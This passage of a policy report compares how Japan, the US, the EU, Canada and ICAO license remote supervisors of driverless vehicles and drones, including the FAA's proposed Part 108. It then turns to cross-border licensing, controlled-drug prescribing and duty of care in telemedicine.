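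Texas is not unusual in having so few rules for remote work. A North Carolina survey of 13 states and the District of Columbia found few requirements specific to remote operation. According to TRB, Ohio's transport department is managing a research project on rules for remote assistance and remote driving that is due to finish in February 2027.

### Japan: a permit for the company, duties for the supervisor

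Japan created its permit by amending the Road Traffic Act in April 2022. The first approval for driverless operation under the Act came on 11 May 2023, for a trial in the town of Eiheiji, according to the economy ministry (METI, 2023).

*特定自動運行に係る許可制度に関する解釈及び運用上の留意事項について* (2023), a circular from the Kagoshima prefectural police (鹿児島県警察), explains why an applicant must show who will carry out the duties that an automated system can't fulfil alone. The system can perceive the road and operate the controls in a driver's place, but traffic law also requires drivers to help injured people after a crash, follow a police officer's directions and make way for fire engines. The system either doesn't do these things or cannot yet do them unaided.

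The company applies to the public safety commission, which oversees the police, in every prefecture on its route. The National Police Agency (警察庁) guide for applicants, *特定自動運行許可に係る申請書等の記載要領* (2024), calls for precise plans. For example, "daytime" is too vague for the hours of service, and the company should supply something like a timetable. It must describe who will teach its staff, how often and for how long. It must also state how many potential supervisors it has and where the workers who go out to stopped vehicles will wait. The commission decides whether the training is long and frequent enough, with no set minimum number of hours.

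The supervisor works either in the vehicle or at a remote monitoring site. Equipment at the site must constantly receive the vehicle's location, sound and clear pictures from all around the vehicle, but it does not have to display them all the time. The supervisor's continuous duty is to check that the equipment works. If the equipment fails, the supervisor must end the driverless operation at once.

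Most of the other duties begin after the vehicle stops. The supervisor checks for an accident, a police order or an emergency vehicle that needs to pass. If the vehicle is stuck on a level crossing, the supervisor must immediately alert railway staff or the police and have it moved, sending people to push it if necessary. After a crash, the supervisor calls the fire service, sends a colleague to the scene and reports to the police.

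A supervisor needs a driving licence only if the company's plan has that person drive the vehicle after the automated operation ends. In general, supervisors must have sight in at least one eye and hearing in at least one ear, be able to use the equipment, and have no other obstacle to carrying out their duties. A commentary in Legal 500, a legal directory, noted that the draft rules did not expressly require a licence. It argued that supervisors should still know something of Japan's traffic rules, since the job includes dealing with illegal parking. The training rules now make the relevant law a compulsory subject.

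Someone who operates a vehicle's controls remotely is a driver in the ordinary legal sense and has all of a driver's duties. The same applies to someone whose job is to operate the controls when conditions require it, even if they haven't yet needed to. A company therefore cannot avoid the rules on drivers by calling its remote drivers supervisors.

The company can fill the supervisor's post from a rota or use another firm's employees. In either case, the police require it, as a condition of the permit, to record who was on duty and when. They also advise or require companies to keep training records and the pictures and sound that the monitoring site received, so that an investigator can find out what the supervisor could see and hear. If a company's permit is revoked, it cannot get another anywhere in Japan for five years. The ban also covers anyone who was a director of the company when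 the cause of the revocation arose, and any other company that has such a person as a director.

### Whether the company is the right licence holder

The best argument for licensing companies is that they control the conditions in which supervisors work. In the hypothetical drone accident, one supervisor was watching forty aircraft when two alerts arrived together. If a regulator could only suspend her personal licence, her replacement would still have to watch forty aircraft, whereas a regulator with power over the company could reduce that number or make the company change the alerts. The proposed American rule for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight would also shift responsibility from the pilot towards the company.

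Companies usually have more money than their employees, but that is a limited reason to license companies instead of individuals, because injured people mostly depend on insurance. Under British legislation from 2018, the insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and the Law Commission wants similar no-fault cover for remote driving. Texas also requires insurance or self-insurance. A state could just as easily license individuals and require insurance, as it does for ordinary motorists. Checking a company's finances is still useful because a company short of money may cut maintenance or leave shifts unfilled.

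A fair objection to company licences is that they weaken personal responsibility. If only the company answers to the regulator, a careless assistant risks losing a job but no official permission, and a manager who understaffs the control room may risk nothing. Japan shows that this is avoidable. Its supervisors have their own duties under the Road Traffic Act, investigators can find out who was on shift, and directors of a company that loses its permit face a five-year bar. The bar may be the most useful of these measures, because directors decide how many people to hire. However, when supervisors have personal duties, a company could overload a worker and then blame the worker for failing in those duties. The Law Commission's test of what was within the driver's knowledge or control is a sensible protection against this.

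A company licence's dependence on inspection is harder to overcome. A state exam checks every licence holder at least once, whether or not an inspector visits the workplace. Under a company licence, the regulator sees a plan and has to find out whether the company follows it. The Law Commission wanted powers to enter control centres for this purpose. Texas has opened an online complaints process, announced in the Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026), but complaints are a poor way to learn about remote staff. A passer-by who reports a car for ignoring a school bus's stop arm cannot see whether the remote assistant was ten hours into a shift or had trained for only an afternoon.

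Withdrawing a licence is also drastic when thousands of people use the service, so a regulator with no milder penalty may tolerate many problems before doing it. Britain's planned fines and compliance notices would help, provided the regulator learns of the problem in time. The regulations under section 12 could make that easier by requiring operators to record who was on duty, how many vehicles each person was supporting and when each person last trained. Companies that run control rooms should already have most of this information, and an inspector could use the records to check a night shift without being there.

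## Drone flights out of sight: from the certified pilot to the responsible company

American drone law is moving from licensing people towards licensing companies. Since 2016 the FAA has required a certified pilot to take charge of each non-recreational flight by a small drone. In August 2025 it proposed letting drones fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) without a certified pilot and making the company that runs them responsible for their safety. Europe and Canada also have rules for these flights, but both still expect a qualified remote pilot.

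### The pilot in command under Part 107

Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, published in the Federal Register (2016) on 28 June 2016, covers drones weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kg). Under section 107.12, the person at the controls must hold a remote pilot certificate or fly under the direct supervision of a certificate holder who can take over at once. Section 107.19 requires a remote pilot in command, who is "directly responsible for and is the final authority as to the operation" of the drone. The pilot in command must make sure the drone would not unduly endanger anyone if it went out of control. Section 107.21 allows the pilot in command to break the other rules as far as an emergency requires.

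Section 107.31 also requires that the pilot be able to see the drone throughout the flight with vision "unaided by any device other than corrective lenses", so binoculars and camera feeds don't count. A second person can watch the drone, but the pilot must still be able to see it, so a company can't extend the range by posting observers along the route. Section 107.35 forbids anyone to act as pilot in command of "more than one unmanned aircraft at the same time".

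An applicant for the FAA's remote pilot certificate must be at least 16, understand English and pass a multiple-choice test on subjects such as airspace, weather and emergency procedures. The FAA requires no medical certificate or flight test, so someone could become a certified remote pilot without ever having flown a drone.

### What a waiver can change

A company can't inspect forty miles of pipeline with a drone that stays within one person's sight. Section 107.200 lets the FAA waive certain rules if it finds that the company can fly safely under the waiver's terms. Section 107.205 lists the rules it can waive, which include the requirement to keep the drone in sight and the limit on how many aircraft one person can fly at once, but not the requirements for a certificate and a pilot in command.

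At a company such as Wing, a pilot with no joystick or camera feed is still the final authority over as many as 100 drones. Part 107 imposed that responsibility on someone who was watching one drone in the sky and could steer it away from a tree. The waiver keeps the pilot responsible without the direct view and control that made the responsibility realistic.

Waivers are also only one of several routes. DroneXL's *New FAA drone rules Part 108 explained* (2025) explains that delivery companies can operate under Part 135, the rules for small air carriers, and that farmers with drones heavier than 55 pounds use a separate statutory exemption. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) calls this arrangement a patchwork. Each company has had to argue its own case, and two companies doing similar work could get different conditions.

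### Two posts without a certificate

The FAA (2025) published its proposed replacement, Part 108, jointly with the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) on 7 August 2025. It would cover delivery, farming, surveying, public safety work and several other uses. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds including their load, and would fly at or below 400 feet and operate from fixed sites with controlled access. The company would need approval for each area and would have to give the area's boundaries and the approximate number of flights a day.

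The proposal would divide the pilot in command's job between two people. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, compliance with the rules, and the training of everyone involved. A flight coordinator would directly oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither would need an FAA certificate.

The operations supervisor has the wider responsibility but does not watch the flights. The role resembles the "Responsible Person" in Wing's waiver, or the safety manager of a small airline. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 explained*, a guide from a drone training company, notes that the FAA would make the operator responsible for ensuring that its supervisors are qualified. Under proposed section 108.305, supervisors would have to know the regulations, the company's policies and the particular aircraft's requirements.

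Section 108.310 covers the flight coordinator, the remote supervisor most relevant to this report. Pilot Institute compares the role to that of a traditional pilot in command, without the formal certification. But the coordinator would have much less control over the aircraft than a pilot does. The drones would have what the FAA calls simplified user interaction, in which a person picks from a few high-level commands and the software works out how to carry them out. A coordinator could tell a drone to return to base, for example, but could not steer it sideways around a chimney.

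Section 108.210 sets no numerical limit on how many drones a coordinator may handle. Nilsson (2025), an aviation lawyer, explains in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* that a company must not assign a coordinator more drones than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. The FAA would judge proposals for flying several drones case by case.

The words "and emergency" do most of the work in that limit. Suppose each drone needs two minutes of a coordinator's attention every five hours. Forty drones would then take up sixteen minutes of each hour, which seems comfortable. If a storm arrives and all forty need two minutes at once, the coordinator has eighty minutes of work and the drones may not have eighty minutes of battery. The company could safely assign forty drones only if the software could land most of them without help. A fixed number would be easier to enforce, but it would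 ignore this difference between one company's software and another's. (Experiments on people who supervise several aircraft give regulators some evidence to work with.)

The government would still vet individuals for the risk that they might misuse a drone, but would leave employers to check whether coordinators understand airspace. The TSA would require supervisors, coordinators and some other staff to undergo a security threat assessment, which at its highest level may include a watchlist check, an immigration check and a fingerprint search for criminal records.

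### Permits and certificates

Companies would need one of two permissions. A permit, which the FAA could issue promptly, would cover lower-risk work and limit the weight of the drones, the size of the fleet and the type of operation. For delivery companies, the proposed limit is 100 active drones weighing at most 55 pounds each. This limit applies to the company's fleet, so it doesn't directly restrict how many drones one coordinator supervises.

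An operating certificate would cover larger, heavier or faster aircraft and larger fleets. The FAA would review the planned operation thoroughly before issuing one and supervise the company more closely afterwards. The company would also have to develop a training programme and a safety management system, a formal routine for finding hazards, estimating their likelihood and severity, addressing them and checking whether that worked. If coordinators kept dismissing the same low-battery alert, for instance, the company should notice this through a working system before a drone came down, and would have to change the alert or the staffing.

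The case for dispensing with certified pilots depends heavily on safety management systems, which permit holders would not need to have. Their staff would still have to be trained on the rules and the aircraft under section 108.315. But a delivery company with 90 drones could have coordinators without certificates, no safety management system and a lighter FAA review, while a company with 300 drones would have many more safeguards in place of certified pilots. A smaller fleet does less harm in total, but its size does not reduce the risk to a person under one of its drones.

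Both kinds of operator would keep detailed records, including the path of every flight, the name of the person assigned to it and the training of staff. Companies would also have to report unplanned landings, loss of control or communication, security breaches and any operation that causes more than $500 of damage. Part 107 requires a report only after a serious injury or comparable damage. The FAA's list does not mention alerts that a coordinator misses without consequence, though reports of these would help the agency judge whether a company has given its coordinators too many aircraft.

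### Why the FAA gave up the pilot's certificate

In the preamble to its proposal, quoted by DroneXL, the FAA argues that certification "is not consistent with the envisioned UAS" (unmanned aircraft systems). The agency expects the flights to be highly automated, with little or no involvement from the person supervising them.

A Part 107 pilot looks for other aircraft, steers, checks the drone before take-off and decides where it can go. Under Part 108, the drone would detect other aircraft that broadcast their position, and a company called an automated data service provider could keep drones apart from each other. Software would steer. The manufacturer would show that the drone met an industry standard, and the operator would maintain it as the manufacturer instructed. The FAA would approve the area in advance. Little would then depend on the pilot's skill, and crashes would be more likely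 to result from mistakes in the software, maintenance or planning, all of which the company controls.

*Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by AUVSI, the main American trade association for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, supports the shift. It argues that a company can fit its procedures and training to the work, with FAA oversight as the main safeguard. The argument has some merit. A coordinator who supervises crop-spraying needs to know about chemicals and wind drift, while one who supervises coffee deliveries does not, and Part 107's general test covers neither job well.

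Automation is a weaker reason for dropping the test itself, however. The FAA never tested remote pilots' skill at the controls, so software that steers doesn't make the test obsolete. The test mostly covers knowledge, such as how to read an airspace chart, how weather affects an aircraft, and what to do when something fails. A coordinator deciding whether to ground twenty drones ahead of a storm needs to understand weather at least as much as someone flying a single drone over a field.

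The proposal also raises a legal difficulty, because federal law forbids anyone to serve as an "airman" without a certificate. The definition includes a person who navigates an aircraft under way as its commander, pilot or crew member. A coordinator who only tells the software to land probably falls outside that definition. A coordinator who diverts a fleet around a fire is closer to navigating, even if the software draws the new routes. California has similar difficulty separating remote assistants from remote drivers.

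### Objections from pilots and drone companies

The FAA received nearly 3,100 comments by the October 2025 deadline, according to *Part 108*, an account by the helicopter industry association VAI, which submitted nineteen pages of its own. Pilots of crewed aircraft worried about collisions, and drone companies objected to some of the limits on what their own people could do.

Under Part 107, a drone gives way to every other aircraft, but the proposal would change this for BVLOS flights. As Ryan reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026), a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to a drone in some circumstances. Aircraft usually broadcast their position with a transmitter called ADS-B Out. Crewed aircraft would keep priority when arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most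 densely populated areas.

The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) argues that many of the rule's provisions would "severely endanger" crewed aircraft at low altitude. The objection is understandable. A crop-spraying pilot without a transmitter, working a few feet above a field and watching for power lines, would have to spot a drone the size of a dining table and get out of its way. The drone might not detect the aircraft, and the coordinator might have no camera. The rule would in effect shift the task of looking out from the drone's pilot to the pilot of the other aircraft, who is at greater risk in a collision.

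The FAA would probably answer that the other pilot can buy a transmitter. *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), notes that the agency had considered requiring ADS-B Out for all low-altitude flights. That would have made every aircraft visible to the drones, at the crewed pilots' expense. AOPA worked with firefighting, agricultural and balloon pilots on joint requests, including simpler right-of-way rules and more open data, according to its *Aviators seek revisions to proposed drone rule*. Daleo's *Pilots concern Part 108 drone proposal* reports that the airline pilots' union shares the concern about crewed aircraft.

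Even some in the drone business criticised the lack of a required certificate. DroneUp, a drone services company, opposes removing the remote pilot and considers "flight coordinator" an ambiguous title that falls short of aviation's standards. Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108* accepts that company responsibility resembles the way corporate aviation works, but raises concerns about standardisation because each operator would define its own training. A coordinator who changed employers might have learned a different procedure for the same emergency, and the new employer would have no common qualification to rely on.

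Other companies want a person to be able to take the controls. DLA Piper (2025), reviewing the comments in October, reports warnings that simplified interfaces would effectively rule out direct control by a pilot. Wing would lose little, since its pilots already work without direct control, but an engineer who flies a drone up to a cracked insulator and edges around it for a better view would lose the main part of the job. Companies with Part 107 waivers also complained that they had no clear way to move to the new rules, even though the FAA would stop granting new BVLOS waivers. They asked for a fast route that would take their safety records into account.

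### A rule still under review

The FAA has missed several deadlines for this rule. Congress told it in 2024 to publish a proposal within four months, but it did not do so until August 2025. President Trump's executive order of June 2025 called for a final rule by February 2026, according to EAA (2025), an association for recreational aviators, but the agency reopened the comment period in January. In its notice, also entitled *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, the agency asked for more views on right of way and on the equipment that makes aircraft electronically visible. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

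Ryan reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 and was still there on 3 December. The statutory deadline is 7 December, sixteen months after the proposal. Draft rules stay confidential during this review, so the public does not yet know whether the FAA has restored some form of pilot certificate or kept the two new posts as proposed. Changes to right of way are more likely than changes to the posts, because the agency asked for more advice on right of way in its January notice.

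### Europe, Canada and international flights

The European Union's main drone law, Implementing Regulation 2019/947, sorts flights by risk. In the "open" category, a pilot keeps a light drone in sight and needs no permission for the flight. Most BVLOS work falls into the "specific" category, in which the operator usually needs an operational authorisation from the national aviation authority. (A third category, "certified", covers the riskiest flights, such as carrying passengers.)

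To get an authorisation, the operator first assesses the flight's risks under Article 11. The assessment describes the flight, identifies the risks to people on the ground and in other aircraft, and proposes ways to reduce them. The standard method is the specific operations risk assessment (SORA). It combines the ground risk, which depends partly on the drone's size and how many people are below, with the chance of meeting another aircraft. The result is one of six levels, and higher levels require stronger evidence that each safeguard works.

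The crew's training is one of those safeguards. At the lowest level of assurance, the operator only has to declare that it has trained its crew. At the middle level, it needs a syllabus with theoretical and practical training. At the highest, an independent body must approve the syllabus and check the crew's competence. In Europe, therefore, an employer can certify its own crew to fly a drone over empty moorland, but a flight over a city requires something close to a state exam.

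Article 8 lists abilities that every remote pilot in the specific category must have. They include managing the flight path and the automation, keeping track of the situation, coping with the workload and handing over to a colleague. This list suits a person watching drones on a screen better than the American test does.

European law allows flights without a remote pilot, but only as autonomous operations, in which the aircraft flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". The operator must then make sure that somebody is responsible for each of the pilot's tasks. A Wing-style flight would not qualify, because the person in the control room can still redirect or land the drone, so the operator would have to designate a remote pilot. The FAA started from how little the person usually does, whereas the European definition depends on whether the person can intervene at all, which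 is easier to establish and harder for a company to dispute.

Europe also has a company licence, the light UAS operator certificate, which lets an organisation with a safety management system approve some of its own operations instead of applying each time. It is similar to the FAA's proposed operating certificate, except that the company must still appoint competent remote pilots.

Canada licenses both the pilot and the company. Since 4 November 2025, operators have not needed a special certificate for each lower-risk BVLOS operation. These are flights in uncontrolled airspace, either away from populated areas or over sparsely populated ones. The pilot needs a certificate for "Level 1 Complex Operations", which requires at least twenty hours of ground school, a written exam and a flight review with an examiner. The company needs its own operator certificate. Canada introduced this practical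 test for BVLOS pilots a few months after the FAA proposed requiring no test.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, takes the most traditional approach. Its standards for a remote pilot licence have applied since November 2022 to international flights under instrument flight rules, the system that airliners use. National authorities issue the licence, which requires a medical assessment and proof of competence. ICAO wrote the standards for large drones that cross borders and share airspace with passenger aircraft, so the licence has little bearing on a delivery drone below 400 feet. If an American company wanted to fly cargo drones to Canada at airliner altitudes, it would need licensed remote pilots in addition to its flight coordinators.

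| Regime | Who holds the licence or permission | Who is in command | Aircraft per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Part 107 | The pilot | Remote pilot in command | One |
| US Part 107 with a BVLOS waiver | The pilot; the company usually holds the waiver | Remote pilot in command | Whatever the waiver allows (100 for Wing) |
| US Part 108, as proposed | The company | No pilot in command; the operations supervisor answers for safety and the flight coordinator oversees flights | No fixed number; as many as the coordinator can safely manage |
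| EU specific category | The company; the pilot must have the competence its authorisation requires | Remote pilot, unless nobody can intervene | No fixed number; depends on the authorisation |
| Canada, lower-risk BVLOS | The pilot and the company | The pilot | In general up to five, if the system is designed for it |
| ICAO, international instrument flights | The pilot and the company | Remote pilot in command | Not set by the licence |

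### Flying without a pilot in command

Suppose the person overseeing a drone flight thinks the wind is getting too strong, but the operations supervisor wants to finish the evening's deliveries. Under Part 107, that person is the pilot in command, who would personally break the law by continuing in unsafe conditions and could lose their certificate. This gives the pilot a reason to refuse and a respectable explanation to give the boss. Under the proposal, a coordinator could still ground the drones, but the company decides who may coordinate its flights and could give the next day's shift to someone more willing. A company with a good safety culture would back the coordinator, so the Part 107 rule matters most at companies without one.

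The FAA could preserve this by giving coordinators an explicit legal power to stop or delay any flight they supervise, and by forbidding employers to punish them for using it in good faith. Coordinators would not need a pilot certificate or the ability to steer the drone to have this power.

The proposal also shares the weakness of employer certification, because a coordinator fired for ignoring alerts could start at another company the next week. The TSA's checks would not reveal the ignored alerts, because ignoring an alert is not usually a crime. The first company would have a record of them, but the second has no right to see it.

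It is reasonable to doubt, however, that the pilot in command was worth much in a control room with 100 drones. Nobody can check the condition of 100 aircraft or follow each of their flights, so the pilot's "final authority" is largely nominal. The FAA is therefore right to want the company to answer for the whole system. But this does not show that the people in the room need no standing of their own. Canada requires both an operator certificate and a pilot certificate, and automation does not make the two incompatible.

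The simplest fix would be to keep a written test for flight coordinators but rewrite it for the work they do. Questions about lost connections, several alerts at once and handing over a shift could replace those about keeping a drone in sight, and the company could provide training on its particular aircraft. Coordinators who passed would hold a certificate that the FAA could suspend. The requirement would matter most for companies with permits, which would otherwise have neither certified staff nor a safety management system.

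## Telemedicine: which licence a distant clinician needs and what care is owed

Doctors who treat patients by video hold a personal licence that an official body can suspend, which flight coordinators would not have under the FAA's proposal. That body has authority only within its own jurisdiction, but in telemedicine the doctor and the patient are often in different ones. Lawmakers have therefore had to decide which jurisdiction's licence the doctor needs. A separate question for the courts has been how much contact, on screen or by telephone, makes a doctor legally responsible for a patient.

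### The patient's state decides

In most American states, a doctor needs a licence from the state where the patient is. *Medical licensing requirements* (2026), a guide from the American Medical Association, notes that few state medical boards accept each other's licences. A doctor therefore needs a separate licence for each state where they have patients, even if they see those patients only by video.

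Shannon MacDonald, a radiation oncologist in Massachusetts, treated a boy for a rare cancer when he was eighteen months old. He is now a teenager in New Jersey and needs a scan every year, because the cancer often returns. He was living in New York when an earlier scan showed an anomaly, and MacDonald could deal with it in a remote consultation. New Jersey forbids her to do the same without a New Jersey licence, and violations carry criminal and civil penalties. MacDonald sued, along with a neurosurgeon from Pittsburgh and several patients.

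The challengers lost, although the federal appeals court accepted much of their argument. In *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners*, Judge Hardiman (2026) agreed that a diagnosis spoken over a video link is speech, and that New Jersey restricts it because of its content. American courts normally apply their most demanding test to such restrictions. The court applied a less demanding test here because a long tradition of regulating a kind of speech can justify one, and New Jersey's law met that test.

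The second licence adds little evidence that the doctor is competent, because New Jersey does not re-examine a doctor in good standing from a state with equivalent standards. It collects forms and fees and runs a background check, which according to the plaintiffs costs $550 and takes three months on average. The licence does give the state authority over the doctor, so a New Jersey patient can complain to a New Jersey board. That has some value, but it requires a lot of paperwork from a specialist who may speak to one patient there once a year. In September 2026 the telehealth lobby group ATA Action and Johns Hopkins started a campaign for federal legislation on the problem (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Launches Cross-State Care Coalition*).

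### A faster route to the same licences

The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact is an agreement between states that speeds up licence applications, but doctors still need a separate licence from each state. The doctor first names a "state of principal license", usually the one where they live or do most of their work. That state verifies the doctor's qualifications, runs a background check and issues a letter of qualification. Doctors need a clean disciplinary record to qualify. Other member states then issue their own licences based on the letter. The compact keeps the usual rule that medicine is practised where the patient is.

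Use of the compact has grown quickly. Boards issued three licences through it in its first month, April 2017, and 3,633 in March 2026, according to the AMA's *What's the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact?* The compact's commission (IMLCC) counted more than 170,000 licences and 49,000 doctors by June 2025 in its *FY2025 Annual Report* (2025). MedTrainer, a compliance software company, puts the totals for mid-2026 at about 221,000 licences and 64,000 doctors, or between three and four licences per doctor.

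By late October 2026, 44 states had joined the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact and 41 were issuing licences through it, according to CompHealth's *Credentialing & Licensing*, a guide from a medical staffing firm. Alaska's law authorising it to join dates from 23 June, according to Verisys' *June 2026 Healthcare Compliance Updates* (2026). A state can take months to start taking part after deciding to join. The compact's commission lists North Carolina as a member from July 2025, but the state's medical board dates its membership from January 2026.

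Once a doctor has the letter, the licence follows fairly quickly. CompHealth gives an average of 22 days from qualification to licence for the year to March 2026, with 47% of licences available within a week. North Carolina took nine days on average, according to the North Carolina Medical Board's *A faster path to NC licensure* (2026). The letter often takes longer, and only 52% of doctors got theirs within 30 days in the year to June 2025. A doctor starting from nothing can therefore expect to wait several weeks, which is much better than three months but still too long for a patient with a worrying scan today.

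The compact also links discipline across states, which matters more for supervising distant workers than faster licensing does. If the principal state suspends or revokes a doctor's licence, the doctor's other compact licences automatically take the same status. If a different member state revokes one, the rest are suspended for 90 days while the other boards decide what to do.

### Europe looks to the doctor's country

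The European Union's *Directive 2011/24/EU* (2011) treats telemedicine as care provided in the member state where the provider is established, wherever the patient is (Article 3(d)). Under Article 4, the laws and quality standards of the provider's state apply. That state must also have a transparent complaints procedure and a system of liability insurance or an equivalent, and patients are entitled to a copy of their treatment record.

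The directive deals mostly with who pays for treatment abroad, so it was unclear how far Article 3(d) reached. The EU's Court of Justice settled this in September 2025, in a case about an Austrian dentist who treated patients in person for a German company that supplied transparent braces. The company planned the treatment in Germany and monitored it through an app. Austria's dental chamber objected that Austrian law requires dentists to practise personally and directly. The court held that Austria could not apply that rule to the remote care from Germany. Vienna's medical chamber told its members in *EuGH C‑115/24* (Ärztekammer für Wien, 2025) that a doctor entitled to practise in their own country does not also have to satisfy the professional rules of the patient's country, as long as the work is purely telemedical.

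The dentist's own work in Austria stayed under Austrian law. If the braces don't fit, the patient may have to find out whether the scan or the plan was wrong before she knows which country's standards applied.

The difference between the European and American rules has more to do with who can discipline the doctor than with training. EU law sets a common minimum training for doctors, but American doctors also train to broadly similar standards, and most take the same national exam before any state will license them. The European rule suits a doctor with patients in ten countries, as well as a company that wants to set up in the country with the most relaxed regulator.

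India's Telemedicine Practice Guidelines of March 2020 allow any registered doctor to consult patients anywhere in the country, but do not cover consultations abroad. Their more detailed rules limit what doctors may do remotely. Doctors may prescribe over-the-counter medicines after any kind of contact, a further list of relatively safe drugs after a first consultation by video, and another list after a follow-up for the same condition. As first issued, the guidelines barred remote prescribing of narcotic and psychotropic drugs. They also forbid AI systems to counsel patients or prescribe, though a doctor may use one for support.

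Australia is closer to the American position. *Cross-border healthcare provided via telemedicine*, by the Australian law firm Hall & Wilcox, explains that Australia's rules on practitioners apply wherever the practitioner is.

### One prescription and two complaints

The law firm Taylor Wessing's *request for a preliminary ruling by federal court of justice* (2026) describes a German company whose website offers treatment for erectile dysfunction, hair loss and acne. The patient fills in a questionnaire, a doctor in Ireland reads the answers and issues a prescription, and a mail-order pharmacy sends the medicine. The doctor and the patient never meet or speak.

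Suppose a man in Munich uses a service like this to get a drug for erectile dysfunction. He also takes a nitrate for angina, and the two drugs together can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. He misreads the question about heart medicines and ticks "no". He collapses, recovers, and complains to the medical regulators in Bavaria and Ireland.

The Bavarian chamber can probably do very little, because the doctor is not one of its members and, for regulatory purposes, the consultation took place in Ireland. It might think the prescription poor practice, as a Munich appeal court did when it held that this condition generally calls for a personal consultation, but it has no licence to take away. The Irish Medical Council can investigate whether a competent doctor would have telephoned the patient before prescribing, and in a serious case it can seek the High Court's approval to suspend the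 doctor or remove them from the register. The patient has to complain in another country and probably in another language, though the directive requires each member state to have a contact point that explains how to do so.

Germany can still act against the company's advertising. German law restricts advertisements for remote treatment that falls short of recognised professional standards, and an association that polices unfair competition has sued under this restriction. In March 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court whether the restriction is lawful when the doctors are in another member state. The directive also does not change the ordinary rules on cross-border lawsuits, so a German court might hear the man's claim for compensation and might apply German law to it, even though Irish standards govern the doctor's licence.

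If the patient were in New Jersey and the doctor in Massachusetts, both regulators could act. New Jersey could revoke any licence the doctor held there, and the Massachusetts board could also discipline the doctor over the prescription. If the doctor had no New Jersey licence, they would have practised illegally there, however good the advice. Under the American rule, doctors must spend time and money before they treat anyone. Under the European rule, the inconvenience falls mostly on the few patients with a complaint, who are less able than doctors to deal with it.

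### Controlled drugs by video

American doctors also need federal permission to prescribe controlled drugs, which the government ranks in schedules by their potential for abuse. Schedule II includes stimulants, such as those used to treat attention deficit disorder. Benzodiazepines and buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, are in the less restricted schedules III to V.

The Ryan Haight Act of 2008 generally requires at least one in-person examination before a doctor prescribes controlled drugs over the internet. It is named after an eighteen-year-old who died of an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller. He got the drug from an online pharmacy, on a prescription from a doctor who had never examined him. The act allowed for a special registration that would exempt doctors from the examination, but the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) did not complete the rules until this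 month. Since March 2020, doctors have relied on temporary pandemic exceptions. The latest is the DEA and Department of Health and Human Services' *Fourth Temporary Extension of COVID-19 Telemedicine Flexibilities for Prescription of Controlled Medications* (2025), which runs to the end of 2026.

The DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies only to clinicians who prescribe to patients they have never examined in person. One registration covers schedules III to V. An advanced registration adds schedule II for seven specialties: psychiatry, hospice care, palliative care, long-term care, paediatrics, neurology and oncology (Kuntz, 2026, *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule*). Clinicians also generally need a DEA registration for each state where their patients are,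 at $55 for three years, and must meet the state's own requirements. Under the DEA's rule on addiction treatment, some patients can still get drugs such as buprenorphine after a telephone call without video (DEA, 2026).

Before prescribing, the clinician must check state databases of controlled-drug prescriptions. The check covers the patient's state, the clinician's state, states that share data with either, and any other state where the clinician has reason to think the patient could collect the drug. This is a sensible substitute for part of the in-person visit, because a database can show that a patient already has the same prescription from two other doctors, which an examination in a clinic might miss.

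The temporary exceptions will continue through 15 August 2027, and clinicians who have applied by then can carry on prescribing by video while they wait for a decision. Pharmacies must start reporting data on these prescriptions in 2028, but clinicians need not report until 2032.

The DEA received 6,475 comments on its draft rule and dropped several proposals. Clinicians may issue more than half of their schedule II prescriptions remotely, and need not be in the same state as the patient. According to *DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances* (Vaidya, 2026), telehealth lobbyists still think parts of the rule could restrict access to drugs. The agency also abandoned, for now, a separate registration for telemedicine platforms, which is the most questionable of its concessions. A platform decides how long appointments last and which questions are on the screening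 form, and it may decide how it pays clinicians, so the case for licensing companies that run control rooms also applies to platforms.

### When a remote contact creates a duty

Whether a doctor held the necessary licence is a separate question from whether the doctor was negligent or harmed anyone. The duty of care traditionally depends on a doctor-patient relationship, which begins when a doctor takes on the diagnosis or treatment of a particular person.

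Distance makes little difference to this test. In *White v. Harris*, a single video session was enough to meet it. A doctor who gives a public webinar on insomnia has not taken on anyone in the audience as a patient. But if a listener types in her symptoms and current medicines, and the doctor replies with a drug and a dose, he has probably taken her on. A website notice that the content is "for information only" is unlikely to help him much, because she has good reason to think the answer was about her.

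A doctor who signs a prescription based on a questionnaire can hardly deny having treated the patient, because a prescription is a medical decision about one person. Questionnaires are still harder to classify, since the patient may think of the form as a shop's order page and the doctor may spend less than a minute on it.

### The same standard without an examination

Once a duty exists, regulators generally hold remote care to the same standard as in-person care. The US Federation of State Medical Boards takes this position in its model telemedicine policy, and India's guidelines apply the same professional and ethical norms to both. If the standard for remote care were lower, doctors would have an incentive to choose the method that gives them less information. Patients who picked a video appointment because it was sooner would also have no easy way of knowing that they had accepted worse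 care.

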